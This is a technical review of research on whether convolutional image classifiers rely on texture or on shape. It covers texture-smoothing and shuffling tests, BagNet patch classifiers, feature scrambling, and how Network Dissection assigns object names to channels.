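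The pattern also holds across most of ImageNet. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy after texture smoothing and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. Zebra, corn and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog with a distinctive wavy coat, depended unusually heavily on texture.

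These results contradict the title of Geirhos and colleagues' paper more than its hypothesis, which was that textures matter more to CNNs than *global* shapes. The basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy from texture smoothing than from the 3-by-3 shuffle, and so did every other network in the table. The main disagreement is over patterns a few dozen pixels wide, which the finer shuffle breaks up.

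### Whether shuffling and smoothing remove only their targets

Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations with image statistics, which show that the two main ones differ greatly in strength. The 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the original shape, averaged over two measures of edge structure. The bilateral filter left 52% of the original texture, averaged over two measures of fine detail. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose far more accuracy from the shuffle.

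Shuffling also adds hard straight edges where unrelated pieces meet. The texture measures don't reflect these added edges, because Burgert and colleagues capped them at the value for the original image. In a separate control, they copied only the two-pixel-wide seams from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with the full shuffle. With a 4-by-4 grid, it kept 81% and 55%. Burgert and colleagues rightly conclude that seams don't explain the whole effect, but the seams alone reduced accuracy by almost half as much as the full shuffle did. Some of that loss comes from real damage to shape, because the seams interrupt the object's contours.

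Training can also prepare a network for this test. CutMix, a common training technique, pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, so the network learns to name objects from rectangular pieces. According to the training settings Burgert and colleagues list, the eight networks trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle, and the four trained without it kept between 22% and 42%. These networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that CutMix is the cause. Still, part of the apparent drop in reliance on local shape may come from training on cut-up pictures, a possibility Burgert and colleagues mention.

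Whether shuffling preserves texture also depends on how texture is defined. Cutting an image into 37-pixel pieces can leave a good sample of fur in each piece, but it may cut through every bottle in a crowd of bottles. Geirhos and colleagues count such a crowd as texture, so by their definition the shuffle can destroy texture as well as shape. Smoothing has the opposite weakness, because it can leave texture in place. A bilateral filter removes fine hair but leaves a zebra's stripes, because the stripes are strong edges.

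### Why another shuffling test gave 58%

Chen and colleagues also shuffled photographs, and their standard ResNet-50 still classified 58% of them correctly. They took this as a sign that it recognises images by texture. Burgert and colleagues' figure of 28% for the same architecture seems to be evidence against this.

Most of the gap comes from the size of the pieces. Chen and colleagues' 58% is an average over 2-by-2, 4-by-4 and 8-by-8 grids, with pieces 112, 56 and 28 pixels wide. Burgert and colleagues' control experiment used the same three grids, and their basic ResNet-50 kept 92%, 55% and 7% of its accuracy. That averages 51%, fairly close to 58%.

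Chen and colleagues also selected their images differently. They tested a standard ResNet-50 and one trained on images with small perturbations designed to cause errors, and kept only the 27,343 validation photographs that both had classified correctly when whole. Their starting accuracy is therefore 100%. Burgert and colleagues also favoured easy pictures, mostly choosing those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so selection probably explains less of the gap than patch size does. Burgert and colleagues' 0.5 threshold also lowers their result, which rose from 28% to 36% for the 6-by-6 grid when they simply took the most probable category.

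An average over such different grids is weak evidence for texture. A 112-pixel piece can contain a dog's whole head, so a network could classify images shuffled in a 2-by-2 grid by recognising heads. The comparison between Chen and colleagues' two networks is more informative because both were tested on the same pictures. The network trained on perturbed images, which had a shape bias of 70%, kept only 34% of its accuracy. So the network with the stronger preference for shape also depended more on the arrangement of the pieces.

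BagNets, CNNs that score small patches separately, recognise many ImageNet photographs from patches about 28 pixels wide. The 7% for the finest grid therefore does not mean that its 28-pixel patches contain too little information.

### A reply from 2026

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to compare shape and texture damage of equal strength. They point out that the edge measures Burgert and colleagues used can mislead, because moving a picture five pixels sideways lowers them sharply even though the object is just as recognisable.

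Their alternative measures how well the 16 categories remain separated after an alteration. They described each picture with a fixed set of image statistics and, using only unaltered pictures, found the combinations that best separate the categories. They then calculated

$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{altered}}{J_{original}}$$

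SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If an alteration lowers $J$ from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, each at many strengths. At similar values of the index, all five CNNs they tested, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

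The result shows how much Burgert and colleagues' ranking depends on the choice of alterations, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking. Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with warping, which bends a picture smoothly without cutting it. A bent ear still looks much like an ear, so warping probably does less damage to local shape. Their blur is also less selective than a bilateral filter, since it softens contours along with surface detail. The new alterations explain part of the reversal even without the index. At one representative setting of each, chosen before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. The index also depends on image statistics that may not capture the information a CNN uses.

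The suppression tests support a narrower claim than either paper's title. Standard CNNs depend heavily on patterns up to a few dozen pixels across, and less on how those patterns are arranged over the whole object. The split of this dependence between texture and local shape varies with how the two are defined and how they are removed from the images.

### Where the preference comes from

CNNs' preference for texture could come from their architecture or their training. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on conflict images, once with the shape as the correct answer and once with the texture. They used three sets of images: Geirhos and colleagues' composites, ImageNet photographs with different kinds of noise as the "texture", and large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The letters give the cleanest comparison because the two tasks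 differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to do so, which shows that these architectures can learn shape.

Convolution doesn't seem to be the cause either. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with local attention in place of convolutions, and its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version.

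Training data had a much larger effect. Random cropping raises texture bias, as the comparison of AlexNet's two scores suggested, and Hermann and colleagues found that the bias weakened steadily as they raised the minimum crop size. They then combined larger crops with random colour changes, blur and noise, applied these changes to more of the pictures, and trained for longer. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. Its shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of the composites, so this network did get better at using shape. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%, but its ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

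Burgert and colleagues' tests on other kinds of images also suggest that the training data influences which cues a network relies on. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial photographs were the most sensitive to texture smoothing, while those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

Recent models cover almost the whole range of scores. Typical networks score between 20% and 40%, according to Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that a large vision transformer trained on captioned pictures scores 60%, and that Imagen, an image generator other researchers had turned into a classifier, scores 99%. People score 96%. But Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes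 fine texture, and Wolff and colleagues found that blurring the test images could account for its advantage. Lu and colleagues started training a ResNet-50 on blurred, low-contrast, dull-coloured pictures and gradually improved them to imitate a child's developing eyesight. It scored 90%, compared with 34% for the same architecture with ordinary training. A version trained this way on ImageNet recognised only 36% of shapes formed by the layout of a natural scene, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Some researchers now word such results more carefully. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes its own network's move towards human scores as a change in preference, not as proof that the network relies less on texture.

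### Shape in the hidden layers of texture-biased networks

Hermann and colleagues also looked for shape information inside networks that classify by texture. They froze an ImageNet-trained network, ran the composites through it and recorded the values in one of its late layers. They trained one linear classifier to predict the shape category from those values and another to predict the texture category. Chance accuracy was 6.25% for each.

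The classifiers identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. From ResNet-50's last convolutional block, they identified shape with 66.2% accuracy and texture with 80.9%. Both networks answer with the texture more often than the shape, but they still carry a good deal of shape information near the output. Shape accuracy then fell through AlexNet's final layers and, in ResNet-50, after the step that averages each channel over all positions.

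An "airplane" channel in a texture-biased ResNet-50 could therefore respond to an airplane's shape even if the network's final classification is based on texture.

However, the result doesn't show that any single channel detects a shape. ResNet-50's last block has 2,048 channels with 49 positions each, and the linear classifier can combine all of these roughly 100,000 values. Suppose one channel responds only to short, dark, curved edges. It will fire at several points along a cat's outline, and the positions of those points give the classifier information about the cat's shape, even though the channel would respond just as well to the rim of a cup. Accuracy drops after ResNet-50 averages over the positions, which suggests that part of the shape information was in where the channels fired.

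The linear classifier was also trained to find shape, and the network's own output layers may never use the same combination of values.

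## Classifying images from small patches alone

Hermann's linear classifiers recovered shape information from networks that classify mostly by texture, but a network's accuracy may depend little on some of the information it contains. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well a CNN can classify images without information about how an object's parts fit together. Their networks, called BagNets, score small patches of an image separately and average the scores. With patches 33 pixels wide, a BagNet comes within seven percentage points of ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

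The name BagNet comes from the bag-of-words method of sorting documents, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Before deep learning, some of the best image classifiers counted small visual patterns in the same way and reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. BagNets also ignore how the patterns are arranged, but they learn the patterns the way other CNNs do.

### Capping the receptive field

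A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 filters replace most of the 3-by-3 filters. A 1-by-1 filter combines the channels at a single position. In the receptive-field formula, a filter of width $k$ widens the patch in proportion to $k - 1$, so a 1-by-1 filter does not widen it.

*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) uses a BagNet to diagnose a muscle disease and describes the layout of the 33-pixel version. One 3-by-3 filter near the input replaces ResNet-50's 7-by-7 filter and pooling step. After that, only the first block in each of the four stages has a 3-by-3 filter. If each of the first three stages also halves the width of the feature map, the receptive field grows as follows.

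| Position of the 3-by-3 filter | Pixels between neighbouring inputs | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Near the input | 1 | 1 + 2×1 = 3 |
| Stage 1 | 1 | 3 + 2×1 = 5 |
| Stage 2 | 2 | 5 + 2×2 = 9 |
| Stage 3 | 4 | 9 + 2×4 = 17 |
| Stage 4 | 8 | 17 + 2×8 = 33 |

The receptive field is 17 pixels wide without the last of these filters and 9 pixels wide without the last two. Brendel and Bethge tested networks with all three field sizes and named them BagNet-33, BagNet-17 and BagNet-9.

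*Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) points out that an ordinary ResNet-50's receptive field is wider than its input, so each supposedly local value may describe the whole image. A value in BagNet-33's last layer can depend on at most about 2% of the image's area.

Brendel and Bethge explain in *bag of local features models*, the guide to their code, that the network takes in the whole image as usual, and that limiting its receptive field has the same effect as splitting the image into patches.

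### From patch scores to an answer

For each patch, the last layer produces 2,048 channel values. A linear classifier turns these into one score per class, and the network averages each class's scores over all the patches:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(w_c \cdot f(x_p) + b_c\right)$$

Here $P$ is the number of patches, $x_p$ the pixels of patch $p$, $f(x_p)$ the patch's 2,048 channel values, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ the learned weights and constant for class $c$. A final step, softmax, raises $e$ to the power of each class's average and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

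Take a picture of a dog on a lawn with just four patches and three classes. The scores are invented.

| Patch | Dog | Cat | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Fur | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Paw | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Softmax gives about 71% for dog, 26% for cat and 3.5% for bicycle. Swapping the eye and the paw, so that the dog has an eye at the end of its leg, only changes the order of the four rows. The averages stay at 3, 2 and 0, so the network gives exactly the same answer. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for a model of this kind, five loose wheels are better evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real one.

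An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages its last activation maps and applies a linear classifier, but each value it averages may depend on the whole image. In a BagNet, each value depends only on one small patch, so a map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each part of the image contributed to the answer.

The order of the patches doesn't affect a BagNet's output, but cutting up a photograph does, because the patches overlap and any that straddle a cut change content. If you cut a 224-pixel image into a 4-by-4 grid of 56-pixel pieces, only 25% of the possible 33-pixel patches lie wholly inside one piece. With an 8-by-8 grid, none do, because the pieces are only 28 pixels wide. In *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019), a standard ResNet-50 classified 87% of a sample of photographs correctly after a 4-by-4 shuffle and 18% after an 8-by-8 shuffle. The 18% figure doesn't prove that ResNet-50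 needs the arrangement of the parts, because the finer cut also breaks up every patch that BagNet-33 uses.

### Accuracy by patch size

The top-5 figures below come from Geirhos and colleagues, who ran BagNets alongside ResNet-50. The top-1 figures, which count only the first answer, come from the same paper for ResNet-50. For the BagNets, they come from *BagNets v2*, a set retrained by berenslab.

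| Network | Patch as share of image area | Top-5 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.16% | 70.0% | 46.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 80.3% | 58.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 86.4% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 76.1% |

Brendel and Bethge report slightly higher top-5 figures, 80.5% for BagNet-17 and 87.6% for BagNet-33, and note that 17-pixel patches are enough to match AlexNet. Even BagNet-9, which uses patches only 9 pixels wide, includes the right class in its top five for 70% of the photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

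The gap between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 is larger than it looks in the top-5 column. BagNet-33 makes nearly twice as many top-5 errors, and its top-1 accuracy is more than ten points lower. Local patterns are therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, but not enough to match ResNet-50.

Published top-1 accuracy figures for BagNets vary. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences* gives 61.3% for BagNet-33. Berenslab found that some layers in the original networks have weights close to zero, which makes the output sensitive to rounding and probably explains the variation. The same BagNet-33 scored from 58.0% to 66.7% depending on the numerical precision used. A retrained version stayed within a tenth of a percentage point.

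Brendel and Bethge also replaced each patch score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. For some thresholds, BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy fell by only three or four points. So counting the patches that look like part of a dog is usually enough to identify a dog, without knowing how strongly each patch looks like one.

### What the informative patches contain

To find out which patterns a BagNet uses to identify a class, Brendel and Bethge ran it on all the validation photographs and selected the patches that scored highest for that class. They did this separately for photographs of the class and photographs of other classes, where a high score pushes the network towards a mistake.

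Many of the patches that give the strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, show human fingers against a greenish background and may include no part of the fish. Anglers tend to hold a tench up for the camera, so fingers predict the label in ImageNet.

Other classes depend on a part of the object, or on something printed on it:

- Flamingos have high-scoring beaks, which leads to confusion with storks and other birds.
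- Typewriter keys often count as evidence for a handheld computer.
- The network identifies book jackets mainly by their lettering, and confuses them with T-shirts and websites.
- For grooms, the best patches show the place where a suit meets a neck, which plenty of other photographs also contain.

In the score maps for whole pictures, much of the evidence for animals similarly comes from eyes and legs, and much of the evidence for a carved pumpkin comes from the glowing edges of its holes. Background contributed little in the ten randomly chosen examples (the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing), so the use of fingers as evidence for a tench is not typical of every class.

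Several of the mistakes make sense if you look only at the patch. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both misclassified a photograph of a cleaver. BagNet-33 called it a Granny Smith apple because the green cucumber in the picture has apple-like edges. The lettering in a picture of a miniskirt led to the answer "book jacket".

A 33-pixel patch at this resolution can hold a whole beak, eye or typewriter key, and these have contours, so they count as local shape by the definitions used in this debate. BagNets can't use the global shape of any object much larger than a patch, but their results don't show that texture is enough. Geirhos and colleagues cite these results in support of the texture hypothesis and describe ImageNet as solvable, in principle, "through texture recognition alone". That claim goes further than the experiment does, unless "texture" includes object parts such as beaks. Part of the problem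 is that texture and shape overlap at this scale. As Kriegeskorte remarked in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale."

### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

A BagNet's architecture limits it to local patterns. Brendel and Bethge ran several tests to see whether ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which don't have this limit, behave like BagNets anyway.

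The correlation between a BagNet's class scores and VGG-16's was 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17 and 0.88 with 33. Brendel and Bethge treat this as only a first hint. Networks that are good at the same task tend to give high scores to the same classes, whatever their methods.

**Texturised images.** The texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues can scramble a photograph, keeping local patterns while losing the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images scrambled this way, which people find much harder to recognise. But the "local" patterns can be large. Gatys and colleagues matched layers up to VGG-19's fourth pooling step, where one value can depend on a patch 124 pixels wide, over half the width of the image. The method also matches the activations of a VGG network, so it tends to preserve whatever such networks respond to. The result fits a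 VGG-16 that ignores the overall layout, but not necessarily one that works from 33-pixel patches.

The same method fails on ResNets and DenseNets (a related design with even more shortcuts between layers). Brendel and Bethge suggest that these networks may combine distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 does. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) instead attributes the failure to a ResNet's shortcuts, which keep adding to the activations until a few huge values dominate the Gram matrices in the deeper layers. If so, the failure is a problem with the synthesis method and isn't evidence about how ResNets recognise objects.

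**Covering several patches at once.** In a BagNet, the effects of covering separate parts of a picture simply add up. Suppose that covering a bicycle's front wheel lowers the bicycle score by 1, and covering the back wheel does the same. Covering both lowers it by 2. A network that needs only one visible wheel might lose almost nothing in either of the first two cases and a great deal in the third. In symbols, if $\ell(x)$ is the class score of image $x$ and $\delta_i$ the change made by covering patch $i$, a BagNet obeys

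$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \Big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\Big)$$

as long as the covered patches lie further apart than the width of its receptive field.

Brendel and Bethge divided photographs into a grid of squares and filled every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together, which covered about a quarter of the picture. For each network, they calculated the correlation between the effect of covering all these squares together and the sum of the effects of covering each one alone. The results for VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks. The correlation can miss interactions, because it would be perfect even if covering all the squares together always had exactly twice the summed effect of covering them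 separately.

**Which parts matter.** Next they used the BagNets' score maps to decide which parts of a photograph to hide from other networks. They covered the 100 highest-scoring squares, each 8 by 8 pixels, which together make up about 13% of the image. For comparison, they also chose squares with four standard methods that calculate importance from the tested network's own internals. DeepLIFT was the best of these. The table gives the average probability the network still gave its original top class, so a lower number means the hidden squares mattered more.

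| Tested network | Squares chosen by DeepLIFT | Squares chosen by BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 37.1% |
| DenseNet-169 | 42.3% | 32.6% |

A BagNet with no access to ResNet-50 identified the pixels ResNet-50 depends on better than a method that had access to it. This is good evidence that both networks rely on the same image regions, but weaker evidence that they use those regions in the same way. A network that responds to the arrangement of two eyes above a muzzle would also perform worse with the eyes covered.

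BagNet-33 and the ordinary networks had trouble with broadly the same classes. Almost any two classifiers would share this pattern if some classes are harder than others, for example because they look alike.

VGG-16 behaves much like a BagNet in these tests. ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 resemble BagNets less closely, and Brendel and Bethge claim only that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part".

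### Why losing position costs so little

Gatys and colleagues' Gram-matrix classifier is about as accurate as BagNet-33, and Geirhos and colleagues cite the two results together. Both classifiers discard the positions of their features, but BagNet-33 also limits each feature to what a small patch shows, whereas each feature in the Gram classifier can depend on the whole image.

Gatys and colleagues trained such a classifier on several layers of VGG-19 and found that accuracy rose with depth. Their explanation is that an object's label doesn't depend on where it is in the photograph, so training favours channels whose values are informative wherever they occur.

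*Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020) shuffled the positions inside one layer of VGG-16 or ResNet-50 at a time. On CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide, shuffling an early layer changed accuracy a lot, but shuffling a late one made little difference. Large receptive fields may also explain this result, since a value in a late layer can easily depend on the whole of such a small image.

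Gram matrices also keep some information about position. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a coloured box in the corner of one source image kept appearing in the same corner of the synthesised copies. They found channels in VGG that activate mainly along the edges of the image, probably because the network pads the border with zeros. A Gram matrix that includes such a channel records which patterns occur near the edge.

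### Whether networks use arrangement when they can

BagNets show that small patches are enough for a certain level of accuracy. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck, 2022) tests whether a network uses more than small patches when its architecture allows it, by giving the network access to more information and then removing it.

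They first trained networks with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels and froze them. They then trained extra layers that could combine the frozen network's outputs across the whole image. In one version the outputs kept their positions, and in another a fixed shuffle rearranged them before they reached the extra layers. The shuffle left every patch of the photograph intact and created no seams, because it moved only the outputs.

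On ImageNet, the extra layers raised accuracy somewhat when the outputs kept their positions and not at all when they were shuffled. Extra layers of only 1-by-1 filters, which can't combine positions, raised it only slightly. The arrangement of local patterns therefore contains useful information, and CNNs learn to use it. With the outputs in place, the gain was much larger for hand-drawn sketches, which have no texture, than on ImageNet, and it was small for a collection of animal photographs.

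The size of the effect also depends on the class. Farahat and colleagues took the version trained without shuffling, shuffled its outputs at test time, and calculated the fraction of each class's score that remained, using a score that combines missed images and false alarms. With 11-pixel patches, the fraction ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across the ImageNet classes that the network had recognised reliably. Scores hardly fell for rapeseed fields, brain coral and zebras, and fell most for water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. For the animal photographs, the range was only 0.61 to 0.96, which agrees with Baker and colleagues' finding that VGG-19 handled the shapes of man-made objects better than those of animals.

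Farahat and colleagues found no sign that the networks represented an object's global shape. Even for sketches, widening the receptive field beyond 47 pixels helped little. They conclude that CNNs combine small patterns into medium-sized ones, such as the face of a zebra, but mostly don't combine those into larger ones. Medium-sized patterns may be the best compromise for a classifier, since tiny patterns occur in too many classes and very large ones vary too much between pictures.

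For *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images in which the same 16 square pieces form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it names both correctly, which guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1% of the time. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, so it uses some information that BagNets lack, but the best vision transformers scored far higher, and one trained on captioned pictures reached 77.8%. The images imitate paintings in black on grey, and this unfamiliar style may have lowered ResNet-50's score.

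### What this means for a channel called "dog"

Each of the 2,048 channels in BagNet-33's last layer has a 33-pixel receptive field. A channel that fires on dogs therefore can't be responding to the layout of a dog that fills the frame, although a tiny dog in the background might fit inside a single patch. Using only these channels, BagNet-33 still puts the right class in its top five for about 86% of ImageNet photographs. A channel can be very useful for recognising dogs without detecting anything larger than an eye, and one useful for recognising tench might not respond to the fish.

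How well small patches work for classification depends as much on the images as on the network. Geirhos and colleagues found that BagNet-9 reached only 10% top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, where the textures come from paintings, even after training on such images.

The BagNet results don't show whether a channel late in ResNet-50 detects a whole object or one small part. Its receptive field covers the whole picture, so it could respond to a head, a body and four legs in the right arrangement, or to the same eye as the BagNet channel. Doshi and colleagues compared whole layers and found that, in every layer of ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activations than two wolves made from different pieces. This suggests that the channels respond mainly to the pieces, but the comparison pools all the channels in a layer, so a few could still respond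 to the arrangement.

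## How channels are given the names of objects

Most procedures for naming a channel either compare the places where it fires with image regions already marked as dogs, wheels or grass, or describe what the images that make it fire most strongly have in common. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method for comparing regions.

### Broden, the collection of marked images

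Comparing regions requires photographs in which someone has marked what is where. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Labels | Examples | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | street, pantry | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | dog, airplane | marked pixels |
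| Part | 234 | head, wheel | marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | wood, food | marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | chequered, honeycombed | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | red, black | every pixel, named by computer |

The rows add up to more than 1,197, probably because some words appear in more than one category. A pixel can also have several labels. A black pixel on a cat's leg, for example, counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

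### From activation map to label

Network Dissection needs no extra training. For each channel, the computer takes these steps:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the channel's activation maps.
2. It finds the firing threshold, the value that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the marked image, filling the gaps by blending neighbouring values (bilinear interpolation).
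4. It keeps the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These form the channel's firing region.
5. It compares the firing region with the marked region of every concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. With $M_k(x)$ as the firing region of channel $k$ in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ as the region marked with concept $c$, the score is

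$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the whole collection before the division, so each pair of channel and concept gets one score. They leave out images with no label in the concept's category, so a picture with only a texture label doesn't affect the score for "dog". The channel takes the name of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04, and otherwise stays unlabelled.

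### How little overlap a label requires

Suppose a channel fires on 1% of all pixels, dogs cover 1%, and the two regions overlap on 0.1%. Their union is 1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.9% of the pixels, so the IoU is 0.1 / 1.9, or 5.3%. If no other concept scores higher, the channel is named "dog", although 90% of the area where it fires is outside the dogs.

The label still carries some information. If the channel fired at random, it would overlap with dogs on only 1% of 1% of the pixels, for an IoU of about 0.5%. The channel in the example overlaps with dogs ten times as much.

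A much stricter cut-off would also exclude some good detectors, because every channel fires on about the same total area. If sky covered 20% of the pixels, a channel that fired on 0.5% of all pixels, every one of them sky, would score only 2.5%. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of labelled channels but not the ranking of the networks.

Many labelled channels score above the minimum. Bau, Zhou and colleagues show selected channels from networks trained to recognise places on the project page for *Network Dissection*. The two "dog" channels from a ResNet score 0.216 and 0.193, and the two from VGG-16 score 0.205 and 0.112. If the firing region and the dogs were equally large, a score of 0.216 would mean that about 36% of that region lay on dogs.

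### What changed in 2020

Bau, Zhu and colleagues revised the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), mainly by replacing the hand-marked images with a segmentation network, which predicts the concept at each pixel. Researchers can therefore use any photographs.

| | 2017 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firing threshold | top 0.5% of positions | top 1% of positions |
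| Source of the marked regions | Broden | a segmentation network |
| Number of concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
| Categories | scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures, colours | objects, parts, materials, colours |
| Cut-off for a label | IoU of 0.04 | IoU of 0.04 |

The segmentation network makes many mistakes. Its average IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials, so a channel's low score can partly reflect these mistakes.

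The 2020 version also drops the texture category, so a channel that responds to a chequered pattern must be labelled as an object, part, material or colour, or left unlabelled. The parts now include the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects, and these labels can be vague. For example, one VGG-16 channel is labelled "person top", though Bau describes it as specific to people wearing hats.

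### What the method finds in different networks

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the labels in the first two layers, and more objects and parts appear in the fifth. VGG-16 shows a similar trend within its last block. In a version trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, Bau and colleagues found channels for 28 object classes in the first convolution of that block and 51 in the third. The number of parts fell slightly, from 25 to 22.

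The training task also affects which labels channels receive. Channels in networks trained on scenes receive a wider variety of labels than those in networks trained on ImageNet, possibly because a scene contains many objects. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by colouring greyscale pictures or solving jigsaw puzzles, have many texture channels but few object channels.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed individual channels as they retrained an ImageNet AlexNet to recognise scenes. Of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. Zhou and colleagues compared the old and new concepts of those 117 channels and found a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31, a similar colour in 18 and a similar type of object in only 13. The other eight had no clear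 similarity.

One channel that had fired on white dogs was labelled "white", then "crystalline", and finally "waterfall". White dogs and waterfalls have little in common except their appearance, so the channel may never have responded to anything specific to dogs. But shape was the most common similarity overall, so the retraining results don't suggest that texture explains most of the object labels.

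### Mixing the channels together

If almost any combination of channels could be given a name, we would learn little about an individual channel from its name. Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They replaced its 256 channels with 256 random weighted sums of all the original channels. This replacement is a rotation, which later layers can reverse, so it loses no information.

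Rotating the layer's representation reduced the number of distinct concepts by 80%. But when Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, accuracy was almost the same with the rotated version (51.7%) as with the unrotated one (51.9%). The labels therefore depend on the particular channels that training produced, not just on the information in the layer.

Mixing the channels removed a smaller share of texture labels than object labels. In a rotation that Bau charts by category, the number of concepts fell from 72 to 18, including a drop from 32 to 5 for objects and from 25 to 10 for textures. Object names therefore seem more closely tied to individual channels than texture names are. But the test can't show whether an "airplane" channel responds to an airplane's outline or its surface, because mixing would probably remove the label in both cases.

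### How often people accepted the labels

Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge the labels. For each channel tested in a scene-trained AlexNet, the workers saw 15 images with the most strongly firing patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the patches. The test covered only the 194 of 256 fifth-layer channels that people had already described convincingly.

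| Layer | Network Dissection labels accepted | Human descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 71% | 91% |

In the fifth layer, workers accepted 75% of the labels for object channels but 39% for texture channels. The texture figure is low partly because of Broden's vocabulary. For example, Network Dissection labelled a channel "chequered" that a person had described as "windows".

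These results show that most object labels fit the images that activate a channel most strongly, but not that the channel detects the object itself. A worker who sees 15 highlighted dogs will accept "dog" even if the channel responds only to the fur.

### Why an object label says little about shape

Broden has 47 labels for textures and none for shapes, so a channel that responds to a long, rounded outline can only be named after something that often has that outline. Bau and colleagues found a GoogLeNet channel that responds to jets and other white ellipsoids, and they show it on the project page as an "airplane" channel with an IoU of 0.144.

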